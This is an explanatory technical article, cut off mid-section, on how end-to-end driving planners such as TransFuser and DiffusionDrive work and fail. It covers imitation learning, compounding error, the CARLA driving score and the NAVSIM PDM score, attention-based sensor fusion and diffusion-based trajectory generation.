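# How End-to-End Driving Models such as TransFuser and DiffusionDrive Fail in Benchmark Tests

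## What a learned driving planner does and how its driving is scored

An end-to-end driving planner is a neural network that takes a car's sensor readings and outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. In the older design, a modular pipeline, one program detects objects, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans a path around them, usually with hand-written rules. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that turns raw sensor data into a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that training can trace an error in the final plan back through every layer of the network and adjust all the layers together. End-to-end driving dates back to 1988, when a small network called ALVINN produced steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder.

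TransFuser and DiffusionDrive are two widely used planners of this family. TransFuser combines camera images with data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by laser. DiffusionDrive generates several candidate paths and ranks them. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate steps between sensor and path and train them to serve the plan. TransFuser, for instance, also learns to detect vehicles and to mark the road on a bird's-eye view, a top-down grid of the car's surroundings.

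### From sensors to steering

The car that the planner drives is called the ego vehicle. At each step, the planner receives sensor data and some indication of the route. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that receives a camera image and a LiDAR scan from a single moment, along with map positions, called target points, that can lie hundreds of metres apart. The planner must work out how to drive from one target point to the next. Other set-ups, such as NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real driving, give less detail about the route. NAVSIM supplies only "left", "straight" or "right" as the route instruction, together with the car's current speed and acceleration.

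The planner outputs a trajectory, which is a list of future positions, called waypoints, at fixed time steps. The distance between waypoints therefore also sets the speed. For example, waypoints 5 metres apart at half-second steps give a planned speed of 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. If the waypoints get closer together along the trajectory, the car is planning to brake.

A separate controller turns the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake. TransFuser uses two PID controllers, which are feedback rules that correct an error based on its current size, its accumulated total over time and how fast it is changing. One sets throttle and brake from the distances between waypoints, and the other sets steering from their direction. Some networks skip this stage and predict the controls directly, but Chen and colleagues note that this can produce discontinuous manoeuvres and makes the network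 specific to one vehicle's dynamics. They saw no clear difference in performance between the two designs.

In a simulator, this cycle typically repeats about ten times a second, so the car follows only roughly the first tenth of a second of each plan before a new one replaces it.

### Learning by imitation

TransFuser learns to plan by imitation learning, which means training a network to reproduce the recorded driving of an expert. The expert may be a human driver, or, in a simulator, a rule-based program with access to the true positions of all objects. For every recorded moment there is a pair: what the sensors registered, and where the expert's car went next. Training adjusts the network until its waypoints lie close to the expert's. TransFuser's main training objective is the sum of the distances between them,

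$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_t^{\text{expert}}\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_t$ is the planned waypoint at step $t$, and the double bars with the subscript 1 add up the forward and the sideways difference. With four waypoints, each half a metre too far to the left, the loss is 2.

This objective is easy to compute but leaves a lot out. It penalises a half-metre deviation towards an empty shoulder as much as one towards a parked lorry. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that two trajectories can be equally far from the expert's even when one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

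The training objective also does not depend on why a prediction is right. A network can lower its loss with any cue that correlates with the expert's action in the training data, including a shortcut, which is a cue that had nothing to do with the expert's decision. Chitta and colleagues describe one example, called the inertia problem. In recorded traffic, a stationary car stays stationary at most moments. A network that learns this pattern predicts well during training, but may never start moving again once it has stopped.

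### Compounding error

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test inputs resemble training inputs. A planner breaks this assumption because its actions affect what the cameras record next. A small mistake can take the car to a position the expert never occupied, where the network has no training examples and can make a larger mistake.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis. Suppose the network chooses a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert met, and has to act $T$ times in a row. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\epsilon$. But at each step the car has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of making its first mistake, which may lead it into situations the expert never met, and it may then go wrong at every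 remaining step, of which there can be nearly $T$. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach the order of $T^2\epsilon$. At ten decisions a second, one minute of driving is 600 decisions. With an error rate of one in 10,000, $T\epsilon$ is 0.06 mistakes a minute and $T^2\epsilon$ is 36.

That is a worst case, though some problems reach it. Much depends on whether the network can recover from its mistakes. Ross and colleagues propose a training method, DAgger, that lets the network drive, asks the expert what it would have done in the situations the network reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. The error rate $\epsilon$ then refers to situations the network actually meets, and the number of extra mistakes is at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most mistakes a single wrong action can add to the rest of the drive. If an expert could correct the error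 within a few steps, $u$ is small. With $u=5$, the bound for the same minute of driving falls from 36 extra mistakes to 0.3. DAgger needs an expert that can respond to new situations during training. A simulator can supply one, but a fixed set of human recordings cannot, and Yang and colleagues observe that recovery manoeuvres are scarce in training data.

The $T^2\epsilon$ result counts right and wrong choices, but steering is continuous, and error can grow faster when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some smooth, stable control problems, any simple imitating policy accumulates error exponentially in the number of steps, even if the expert is simple too. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that a better learning procedure alone will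 not help, and instead studies two remedies, committing to several actions at a time and gathering more varied demonstrations. Both papers analyze constructed classes of problems, so they show that error can grow this fast, but not how fast it grows for a particular planner on a road. Measuring that requires letting the planner drive.

### Half a metre, in two kinds of test

An open-loop test gives the planner frames from a recorded drive and scores its plans, which never move the car. In a closed-loop test the model drives, so each action changes the input it receives next.

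Suppose the recording starts with the car in the middle of its lane, and the planner puts its waypoints half a metre too far to the right. A traditional open-loop test measures the distance to the expert's path and reports an error of 0.5 metres, which is a good result. In the next recorded frame the car is still in the middle of the lane, because the expert kept it there, so the planner's mistake has no effect on the rest of the test.

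In a closed-loop test the controller carries out the plan, and the car is now half a metre off centre. A car 1.84 metres wide has 83 centimetres to spare on each side when centred in a 3.5-metre lane, so it is still within the lane. But the next camera image shows the road from a position that seldom occurs in the training data. A robust planner steers back, but one that makes the same half-metre error again from the new position puts the car's right-hand side 17 centimetres over the line, where the view is even less familiar. Yang and colleagues illustrate why imitation alone falls short with the same kind of lane-centring error, which grows until the car leaves the drivable area.

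*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested several planners both open-loop and closed-loop in CARLA, the simulator in which researchers run most closed-loop tests of such models. Among planners that had learned the data reasonably well, open-loop error was a poor guide to which one drove better. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres on average, and finished 9.5% of its routes without an infraction, while DriveAdapter had a larger error, 1.01 metres, and finished 30.7% without one. Open-loop error was still useful for spotting a very bad planner. A network that received no camera or LiDAR data had an error of 3.64 metres and finished no route without an infraction.

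Closed-loop tests also have drawbacks. CARLA's images come from a graphics engine and do not look like real camera images. Results vary from one run to the next, and runs are slow. Chitta and colleagues put a single evaluation on the official CARLA leaderboard at more than 100 hours. Researchers therefore still use open-loop tests on real recordings, but with better scoring than plain distance. NAVSIM is the main example.

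### The driving score and the success rate

CARLA's main measure, the driving score, multiplies progress by penalties. For $N$ routes it is

$$\text{driving score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\prod_{j}p_j^{\,n_{ij}} ,$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed, $p_j$ is the factor for an infraction of type $j$, and $n_{ij}$ is how often it occurred on that route. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* sets the factors at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static element, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. Take a car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light:

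$$80\times 0.60\times 0.70=33.6 .$$

A route ends immediately if, for example, the car strays more than 30 metres from it or takes no action for 180 seconds. The car keeps the score it has at that point.

Jia and colleagues define the success rate as the share of routes on which the car reaches the destination in time and without any infraction. The route above counts as a failure, and so does a route on which the car's only mistake is running one red light. A planner that did this on every route would have a driving score of 70 and a success rate of zero.

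Multiplying penalties has two odd effects on long routes. The first is that scores vary widely for fairly similar driving. Jia and colleagues compare three runs that each complete 90% of a route but run no, one and two red lights. They score 90, 63 and 44.1. Bench2Drive therefore uses 220 short routes of about 150 metres, each with a single traffic scenario. The second is that stopping early can raise the score. CARLA reported that participants had found they scored best by ending a run partway through the route, before they could incur more penalties. Its leaderboard changed the rule in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* adds up the infractions in a denominator, so that the penalty is $1/(1+\sum_j c_j n_j)$, where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is their coefficient, such as $0.70$ for hitting a vehicle and $0.40$ for running a red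 light. The example route now scores $80/2.1$, or about 38.1.

A planner that hits one vehicle in every quarter of a route shows what the change does:

| Part of route driven | Vehicles hit | Multiplied penalties | Leaderboard 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| 75% | 3 | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| 100% | 4 | 13.0 | 26.3 |

When penalties are multiplied, this planner gets its highest score by stopping halfway through the route, but under the newer rule it scores higher if it continues. Scores from the two rules are not comparable. TransFuser's original results and Bench2Drive both use multiplied penalties.

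Even within Bench2Drive, there are two scoring conventions. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that one multiplies the score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly, while the other reports speed separately and allows more time. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second, so an eight-point gap between two papers may come entirely from the choice of convention.

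More seriously, the driving score can favour the wrong behaviour. If a road is completely blocked 40% of the way along the route, a car that correctly stops scores 40, while a car that pushes past a parked vehicle and finishes scores $100\times0.60=60$. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tests such a scene in CARLA, with two parked cars that leave either no gap or one too narrow to pass. SimLingo, a planner based on a vision-language model, made contact in all 12 of its runs and averaged 52.2. TransFuser++, a later version of TransFuser, stopped in all 12 and averaged 40.6. A ranking by driving score alone would have put SimLingo ahead of every planner that stopped correctly. Making contact did not always lead to a higher score, since another planner that did so in every run averaged only 36.1.

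### The PDM score

NAVSIM scores a single plan. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a trajectory for the next 4 seconds (*NAVSIM*, 2024). A simple model of the car then follows that trajectory on a top-down map, while the other road users move as they did in the recording, without reacting to the car. The test is open-loop because the planner receives no new images, but it scores the simulated outcome of the plan rather than its distance from the human driver's path, so a safe plan that differs from the human's can still score well.

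The result is the PDM score, or PDMS, named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model:

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12} .$$

If either of the two factors in front is 0, the whole score is 0. NC, "no at-fault collision", is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle through its own fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. The fraction is a weighted average of EP, TTC and C. EP, ego progress, is the distance the car covers along the route as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely have covered. TTC, time to collision, drops from 1 to 0 if at any moment the car would hit something too soon by continuing straight at its current speed. C, comfort, depends on limits for acceleration and jerk.

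Consider a plan that stays on the road, hits nothing, keeps its margins, rides smoothly and covers 80% of the possible distance. It scores

$$1\times1\times\frac{5\times0.8+5\times1+2\times1}{12}=\frac{11}{12}\approx0.92 .$$

A second plan is identical except that it leaves the drivable area in a bend, so its DAC and score are both 0. The benchmark result is the average score over all scenes, usually given as a percentage.

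The half-metre drift would probably not lower the score here, because the car is still on drivable ground after 4 seconds and the formula has no term for lane keeping. It also has no term for traffic lights; an extended version, the EPDMS, adds both. A stationary car that plans to stay still on a free road still scores $7/12$, or 0.58, because it gets nothing for progress but full marks for the rest. Wang and colleagues note that NAVSIM has no real counterpart to CARLA's penalty for slow driving. The *NAVSIM* paper warns that a high PDM score does not always mean good closed-loop driving, since the procedure leaves out compounding error and the reactions of other drivers, and it recommends CARLA as a complement.

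### Six ways to fail

Neither score identifies which mistakes a planner made, so Chitta and colleagues also count each type of infraction per kilometre. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses CARLA scenes that are each designed to provoke a particular mistake. Six failures recur in such tests, and the points lost for each differ greatly between the two scores.

| Failure | In the CARLA driving score (multiplied form) | In the PDM score |
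|---|---|---|
| Leaving the road | the off-road stretch earns nothing | zero |
| Colliding with a moving road user | factor 0.50 (pedestrian) or 0.60 (vehicle) | zero if at fault |
| Not stopping for an obstacle | factor 0.60 (vehicle) or 0.65 (static element) | zero (vehicle) or half (static object) |
| Stalling | route ends after 180 seconds; the rest earns nothing | loss of progress only |
| Not following the route | route ends 30 metres off course | loss of progress, if the car stays on the road |
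| Reacting to something harmless | no penalty of its own | loss of progress or comfort |

Colliding with a moving road user and failing to stop for an obstacle are separate entries because avoiding them takes different abilities. Avoiding a cyclist requires some estimate of where the cyclist will be in two seconds. A planner can stop for a lorry parked across the road without such a prediction, but detecting the lorry may not be enough to make it stop. Gerstenecker and colleagues show a case in which TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive on at full speed.

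Stalling means standing still when the way is clear. From the outside it can look exactly like correct waiting, and the two are often indistinguishable within a 4-second plan. When the road is completely blocked, stopping is correct, regardless of its effect on the driving score.

Not following the route covers missed turns and wrong exits, even if the car otherwise drives well. Reacting to something harmless is the opposite of missing an obstacle. The examples in *Fail2Drive* include a traffic cone in the neighbouring lane and pedestrians standing safely on the pavement, neither of which should change how the car drives. A planner that has learned to change lanes whenever a cone appears will swerve here too, but the error lowers the driving score only if the car then collides with something or misses part of its route.

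## How TransFuser combines camera and LiDAR into a plan

TransFuser merges camera images and LiDAR scans inside one network. A camera image shows whether a traffic light is red but gives only indirect clues about distance. A LiDAR scan measures distance directly but does not record colour. The developers' *History of the TransFuser Family* lists seven versions, from 2021 to 2025. Chitta and colleagues tested the third version, from 2022, in CARLA, removing or replacing its parts to find out what each contributed.

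### From sensor data to tokens

The car carries three cameras, one pointing straight ahead and one turned 60 degrees to each side. TransFuser crops the three pictures to remove the distortion at their edges and joins them into one image 704 pixels wide and 160 high. This image covers 132 degrees, enough to show both near and far traffic lights in every public CARLA town.

A LiDAR scan is an unordered set of points, so TransFuser first sorts the points into a top-down grid. The grid covers 32 metres ahead of the car and 16 metres to each side, divided into 256 by 256 square cells with 12.5-centimetre sides. One layer of the grid counts the points in each cell that are at or below ground level, and a second counts the points above it. A third layer marks the target point.

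Each grid then passes through its own convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over its input and produces coarser and coarser grids with more numbers in each cell. The image branch starts from weights that had already learned to classify photographs, while the LiDAR branch learns from scratch. Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Material for TransFuser*, give the size of the grids at the four stages where the branches exchange information:

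| Stage | Image grid | LiDAR grid | Numbers per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 × 176 | 64 × 64 | 72 |
| 2 | 20 × 88 | 32 × 32 | 216 |
| 3 | 10 × 44 | 16 × 16 | 576 |
| 4 | 5 × 22 | 8 × 8 | 1,512 |

At every stage, a transformer, which is a network built from attention layers, exchanges information between the image and LiDAR grids. Comparing every cell of the larger grids would take too much computation, so TransFuser first averages them down to the size of the last stage's grids, which have 110 image cells and 64 LiDAR cells. Each cell's list of numbers becomes one token. An image token covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a LiDAR token covers 4 by 4 metres of ground.

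### What the attention formula computes

Let $F$ be a table with one row for each of the 174 tokens. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value:

$$Q=FM^{q},\qquad K=FM^{k},\qquad V=FM^{v}.$$

Attention then computes

$$A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_k}}\right)V .$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of tokens, $174\times174=30{,}276$ in all. The score is high when one token's query matches the other's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_k}$, where $D_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing with $D_k$. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and multiplying by $V$ gives each token a weighted average of all the values.

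In a simple example with three tokens, the token for the road ahead has a score of 2 with the image patch that contains a traffic light, 0 with a patch of trees and 0 with itself. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of what the road token receives comes from the traffic light patch. Researchers describe this by saying that the road token "attends to" the light.

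A small network processes the result and adds it to the original token. Each transformer repeats this in four layers, and each layer runs four sets of matrices, called heads, in parallel. TransFuser then arranges the tokens back into two grids, enlarges these to their size before the averaging and adds them to the existing features. The next convolutional stage therefore works on image features that contain LiDAR information and LiDAR features that contain image information.

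The attention formula contains no camera angles or mounting positions, so the network has to learn from the training data which part of the image corresponds to which piece of ground. The formula also doesn't account for the order of the tokens, so TransFuser adds a learned position code to each one.

### Why attention should help at junctions

Chitta and colleagues designed TransFuser with junctions in mind. To cross a junction, a car must relate a traffic light on the far side to a van approaching from the left, even though the two are far apart in the image and on the ground. Most earlier fusion methods came from object detection and combine camera and LiDAR features only where they refer to the same place. This works well for detecting the van, because its pixels and laser points belong to one object, but it does not relate the van to the light. Attention scores every pair of tokens regardless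 of distance, so it can relate the two in one step.

To test this, Chitta and colleagues built two other networks with the same encoders. Late fusion drops the transformers, runs the branches separately and adds their outputs at the end. Geometric fusion replaces the transformers with projection. For each LiDAR cell, it picks five laser points, finds the matching pixels and adds the image features at those pixels. It does the same in the opposite direction, adding LiDAR features to the image branch. All the networks drove Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes that average 1.5 kilometres, in the densest traffic the simulator allows.

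| Network | Driving score, Longest6 | Collisions per km | Driving score, CARLA leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 22.5 | 4.96 | 26.1 |
| Geometric fusion | 27.3 | 4.87 | 41.7 |
| Camera only, with attention | 37.3 | 3.87 | 45.2 |
| TransFuser | 47.3 | 2.55 | 61.2 |

TransFuser had 48.6% fewer collisions per kilometre than late fusion and 47.6% fewer than geometric fusion. It also ran faster than geometric fusion, at 28 milliseconds per frame against 44, because geometric fusion spends time looking up matching points. The camera-only network, which has attention but no LiDAR input, also collided less often than both networks that had LiDAR but no attention.

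The size of TransFuser's advantage is less certain. The scores in the table come from ensembles, which combine three separately trained copies of each network. The researchers also tested the copies one by one, this time with a hand-written rule that stops the car if laser points appear in a small area directly ahead. TransFuser's three copies averaged 49.5, 51.6 and 56.7, and those of geometric fusion 43.1, 37.0 and 49.3. TransFuser's average lead was about 9 points instead of 20, and its worst copy scored about the same as geometric fusion's best. A likely reason for the smaller lead is that the braking rule prevented some of geometric fusion's collisions.

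These results also do not show that junctions account for the difference, because the routes mix junctions with many other situations. The explanation that the rival networks head for the goal and ignore obstacles is a hypothesis. The attention weights offer some indirect support. Chitta and colleagues looked at the five tokens that each token attended to most strongly at junctions. In the last transformer, between 90% and 100% of LiDAR tokens, depending on the head, had at least one image token among their top five. Many of the strongest links led to areas near vehicles and traffic lights.

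The earlier transformers did much less of this. In the first, image tokens attended to the same LiDAR area just in front of the car in nearly every scene, and almost no LiDAR tokens attended to the image. In the third, the LiDAR tokens did attend to the image, but always to a region near its bottom edge. Consistent with this, a network with only the last of the four transformers scored 49.4, about the same as the worst copy of the full model. Networks that passed information in only one direction scored 46.4 and 48.0. Switching to an older, smaller pair of convolutional encoders had a larger effect, lowering the score to 42.0. Each variant was trained only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

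### From 512 numbers to the steering wheel

After the last exchange, TransFuser averages each grid over all its positions, reduces each result to a list of 512 numbers and adds the two lists. The resulting vector is all the planning stage receives about the scene. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, suspect that the averaging discards too much of the spatial layout. They show a scene in which TransFuser's map of the road is quite accurate but its planned path leaves the lane.

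A small network compresses the 512 numbers to 64, which become the starting memory of a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a network that updates its memory at every step. The GRU begins at the car's own position, $(0,0)$. At each of four steps it takes in the current position and the target point, and outputs a displacement to the next waypoint:

$$\mathbf{w}_t=\mathbf{w}_{t-1}+\delta\mathbf{w}_t .$$

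The target point enters the network twice, once in the LiDAR grid and once as a direct input to the GRU. Leaving it out of the grid made no clear difference (54.8), so the direct input seems to be enough. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) argue in *LEAD* that the GRU is a bottleneck that favours the target point over the scene. When they removed the GRU from a later version of TransFuser and supplied the target point as a token alongside the scene tokens, the driving score on an updated Longest6 rose from 34.1 to 40.7.

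Suppose the four displacements are 2, 2, 1.5 and 0.5 metres straight ahead, at half-second intervals. The waypoints then lie 2, 4, 5.5 and 6 metres in front of the car, which is a plan to brake. But the controller sets its target speed only from the distance between the first two waypoints, which is 2 metres in half a second, or 4 metres per second. It steers towards the midpoint of the same two. Chitta and colleagues found that this worked best in CARLA. The third and fourth waypoints don't affect the car, so it starts braking only when a later plan shows the slowdown between the first two waypoints. If the target speed is very low, or too far below the car's current speed, the controller cuts the throttle and brakes fully.

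An error near the end of a plan can therefore reduce a planner's score for a scene to zero in NAVSIM, while in CARLA the planner may correct the error in a later plan before the car reaches that point.

### What the training rewards

The main loss compares the planned waypoints with those of a rule-based expert, which drove about 3,500 training routes and supplied 228,000 frames. Inside junctions, the expert uses the true speeds of other road users to predict where they will move over the next 4 seconds, and it stops if its own path would cross theirs. TransFuser has to reproduce the resulting waypoints from sensor data alone.

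Four auxiliary tasks, extra outputs that the network learns alongside the plan, help it extract useful features:

- From the image branch, it predicts the distance of each pixel.
- Also from the image, it assigns each pixel to one of seven classes, among them vehicle, pedestrian, lane marking and red light.
- From the LiDAR branch, it draws a top-down map of road and lane markings.
- On the same top-down grid, it marks the position, size and orientation of other vehicles.

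The simulator supplies the correct answers for all four, so this extra supervision needs no human labelling.

When trained without any auxiliary tasks, TransFuser had a driving score of 44.3, compared with 49.5 to 56.7 for the three copies trained with all four. The score was lower mainly because route completion fell from over 90% to 78%. The infraction penalty factor of 0.58 was within the full model's range. Leaving out any single task gave scores between 51.0 and 56.2, which are within the range of the three full copies, so the experiment does not show which task matters most.

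These outputs do not feed into the plan. The vehicle detector and the waypoint network use the same features, but no part of the network compares the waypoints with the detected vehicles. The model can therefore detect a vehicle correctly and still plan to drive straight into it, as TransFuser++ did in the *Fail2Drive* example of a blocked road. When diagnosing a failure, a correct detection shows only that the features included the vehicle.

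### Latent TransFuser

The camera-only network in the comparison above is Latent TransFuser (LTF). It keeps TransFuser's whole architecture, including the LiDAR branch, but replaces the laser counts with a fixed grid of coordinates that run from −1 to 1 in each direction. The grid is the same in every scene, so it contains no information about the surroundings.

The branch still has to draw the road map and mark the vehicles from above, and it can only get the information from the image tokens. During training, the attention layers therefore learn to project the camera's perspective into a top-down view. When Chitta and colleagues replaced LTF's transformers with simple fully connected networks, its driving score fell from about 50 to 38.7.

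How much the LiDAR adds depends on the test. On Longest6, the TransFuser ensemble scored 10 points higher than the LTF ensemble. With the braking rule, the average gap between individually trained copies was only 2.5 points, but in those runs the LTF car also carried a LiDAR sensor, which triggered the rule. Even this crude use of LiDAR for emergency stops seems to recover much of what LTF lacks. The two models were nearly level on real recordings, where *NAVSIM* reports average PDM scores of 83.9 for TransFuser and 83.5 for LTF over three training runs each, with a spread of about half a point.

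### The version in NAVSIM

The NAVSIM benchmark's baseline is also called "TransFuser", but it is a different network. *History of the TransFuser Family* numbers it 3.5 because it combines the architecture and sensor set-up of TransFuser++ with the 2022 model's training schedule and output type. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes a lighter design that trains in about a day on one graphics card.

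| | CARLA, 2022 | NAVSIM, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 704 × 160 pixels, 132° | 1024 × 256 pixels, about 140° |
| LiDAR | 32 m ahead, 16 m to each side | 32 m in all four directions |
| Route information | target point | left, straight or right |
| Own speed and acceleration | no | yes |
| Auxiliary tasks | depth, pixel classes, road map, vehicles | top-down map, vehicles |
| Output | four waypoints, one after another | one 4-second trajectory, all at once |

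This version replaces the single averaged vector and the GRU with a transformer decoder. One learned query for the ego vehicle collects information from the top-down features by attention, and a small network turns the result directly into a trajectory. Another 30 queries detect vehicles. The trajectory loss is still the sum of absolute differences, now measured against a human driver's trajectory. NAVSIM's LTF replaces the LiDAR grid with learned numbers rather than fixed coordinates.

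Two of these differences limit which findings carry over from one benchmark to the other. The NAVSIM version receives no target point, so it cannot fail by steering towards one. It also has no auxiliary task for traffic lights, because NAVSIM has no labels for the pixel classes and the classes on its top-down map include pedestrians and static objects but no lights. The network can still learn what a red light means from human drivers who stop at it, but with less supervision than in CARLA.

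The ablations also differ. The full model's PDM score ranged from 83.3 to 84.4 across three runs. Removing the top-down map lowered the score to 81.6, and removing vehicle detection did not change it. Cutting the LiDAR range to 16 metres gave 79.1, worse than using no LiDAR. *NAVSIM* suggests that the range affects the score through the auxiliary tasks, which use the LiDAR's coordinates and become too easy or too hard when the range changes.

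### One moment, no view behind, one plan

The 2022 model uses a camera image and a LiDAR scan from a single moment, so neither shows how fast other road users are moving. A van 15 metres to the left looks much the same whether it is waiting or approaching at 10 metres per second, only 1.5 seconds away. The expert that the network imitates can distinguish the two cases and stops only for the approaching van, so the network has to learn two different responses to nearly the same input. Attention can relate the van to the traffic light, but it can't detect the van's movement without an earlier frame. Chitta and colleagues chose this design because earlier studies had found that a history of observations does not always improve imitation learning, but they expect that reducing collisions at junctions will probably require input from several moments.

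The model also has no data from behind the car, which it would need for changing lanes in traffic. Chitta and colleagues attribute this to the sensor limits of the CARLA leaderboard, but for the LiDAR it was partly their choice. In their supplement, they explain that the simulated sensor returns the front and rear halves of its scan in turn, and that they kept only the front. Jaeger and colleagues switched to a full circle when they rebuilt TransFuser to make lane changes safe. The NAVSIM version does have LiDAR data from behind, but using it would do little to improve the model's score, because the benchmark does not count a vehicle running into the back of the ego vehicle as the planner's fault.

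Both versions output a single trajectory even when several would be reasonable. Suppose that in half of all similar recordings the expert drove on at 29 km/h and in the other half it stopped. A loss based on absolute differences is then the same for every speed from 0 to 29 km/h, so training doesn't discourage speeds in between, even though the expert never chose them. Jaeger and colleagues found that an improved TransFuser planned speeds across this whole range, although the expert it was trained on used only four target speeds (0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h). In CARLA such compromises sometimes help, since a car that slows down when the situation is unclear has more time to stop for a cyclist who cuts in. Compromising between two paths is more dangerous, because if human drivers pass an obstacle on the left about as often as on the right, the average path leads into it. Recordings of human drivers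 can create this problem, but CARLA's expert rarely does because its path is fixed in advance.

Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, extended TransFuser to choose from many candidate trajectories. It scored 92.7, against 84.8 for the TransFuser baseline. Hydra-MDP also learned to predict the benchmark's own subscores for things like collisions and staying on the road, and used them to choose a trajectory, so having more candidates explains only part of the gain.

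## How DiffusionDrive generates and ranks candidate trajectories

DiffusionDrive keeps TransFuser's sensor encoders and replaces the part that outputs the plan. TransFuser computes one trajectory, whereas DiffusionDrive generates 20, gives each a confidence score and outputs the one with the highest score. DiffusionDrive adapts its candidates to the scene, while Hydra-MDP chooses from a fixed list. *DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a PDM score of 88.1, a record at the time, against 84.0 for TransFuser and 86.5 for a version of Hydra-MDP that has the same image encoder and chooses from 8,192 trajectories. By November 2026, *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had reached 95.5.

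### Generating a trajectory from noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$ and adds noise to it:

$$\tau^{i}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\;\tau^{0}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\epsilon .$$

$\epsilon$ contains one random number per coordinate, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The index $i$ is the noise level, and $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from almost 1 at the lowest level to almost 0 at the highest, where almost nothing of the recorded trajectory remains. When $\bar\alpha_i=0.64$, the result is 0.8 times the recorded trajectory plus 0.6 times the noise. The network receives the noisy trajectory, the noise level and the features of the scene, and learns to output the recorded trajectory.

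To generate a new trajectory, the planner starts from pure noise. The network estimates the clean trajectory, and a sampling rule moves the noisy version part of the way towards this estimate. These two steps repeat at successively lower noise levels until no noise is left.

Diffusion is attractive for planning because the starting noise can determine which path the model generates. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, the model can turn some noise samples into the left-hand path and others into the right-hand one, instead of averaging the two.

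### Twenty samples, nearly one path

Liao and colleagues first tried the simplest version of this idea. They replaced the small network at the end of TransFuser with a standard diffusion model that takes 20 denoising steps, and named the result TransfuserDP. Its PDM score was 84.6. The improvement over TransFuser is smaller than the spread between TransFuser's training runs, so it may be due to chance. Each denoising step took 6.5 milliseconds, so the planning stage took 130 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 for TransFuser, and the frame rate fell from 60 to 7 per second.

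The samples also failed to offer a choice. When Liao and colleagues started from 20 different noise samples, they got 20 trajectories that nearly coincided. This is mode collapse: a generator meant to give different options gives nearly the same one each time. They measure it with a diversity score,

$$D=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{Area}\left(\tau_i\cap\bigcup_{j}\tau_j\right)}{\text{Area}\left(\tau_i\cup\bigcup_{j}\tau_j\right)} ,$$

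which treats each trajectory as a strip of ground and compares it with the area that all $N$ strips cover together. Every strip lies inside that total area, so the fraction is simply the strip's share of it. If all the trajectories are identical, each covers the whole area and $D$ is 0. Twenty equal strips with no overlap would each cover a twentieth, for a $D$ of 95%. TransfuserDP scored 11%, which means that an average sample covered 89% of the ground that all 20 covered together. The measure ignores quality. Twenty trajectories into 20 different walls would have an excellent $D$.

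*DIVER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this collapse to the training data. Each recorded scene has only one human trajectory, so a model that fits the data perfectly maps every noise sample to that trajectory. This is strictly true only if the network treats every scene as unique. Real networks generalise across similar scenes in which drivers made different choices, which leaves some room for variety, but 11% is still close to complete collapse.

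### Starting from anchors

DiffusionDrive starts from typical driving manoeuvres instead of pure noise. Liao and colleagues grouped the human trajectories in the training data into 20 clusters and took the centre of each as an anchor. One anchor might be a gentle left turn, another a stop within a few metres. The planner adds a little noise to each anchor $a_k$:

$$\tau_k^{i}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\;a_k+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\epsilon .$$

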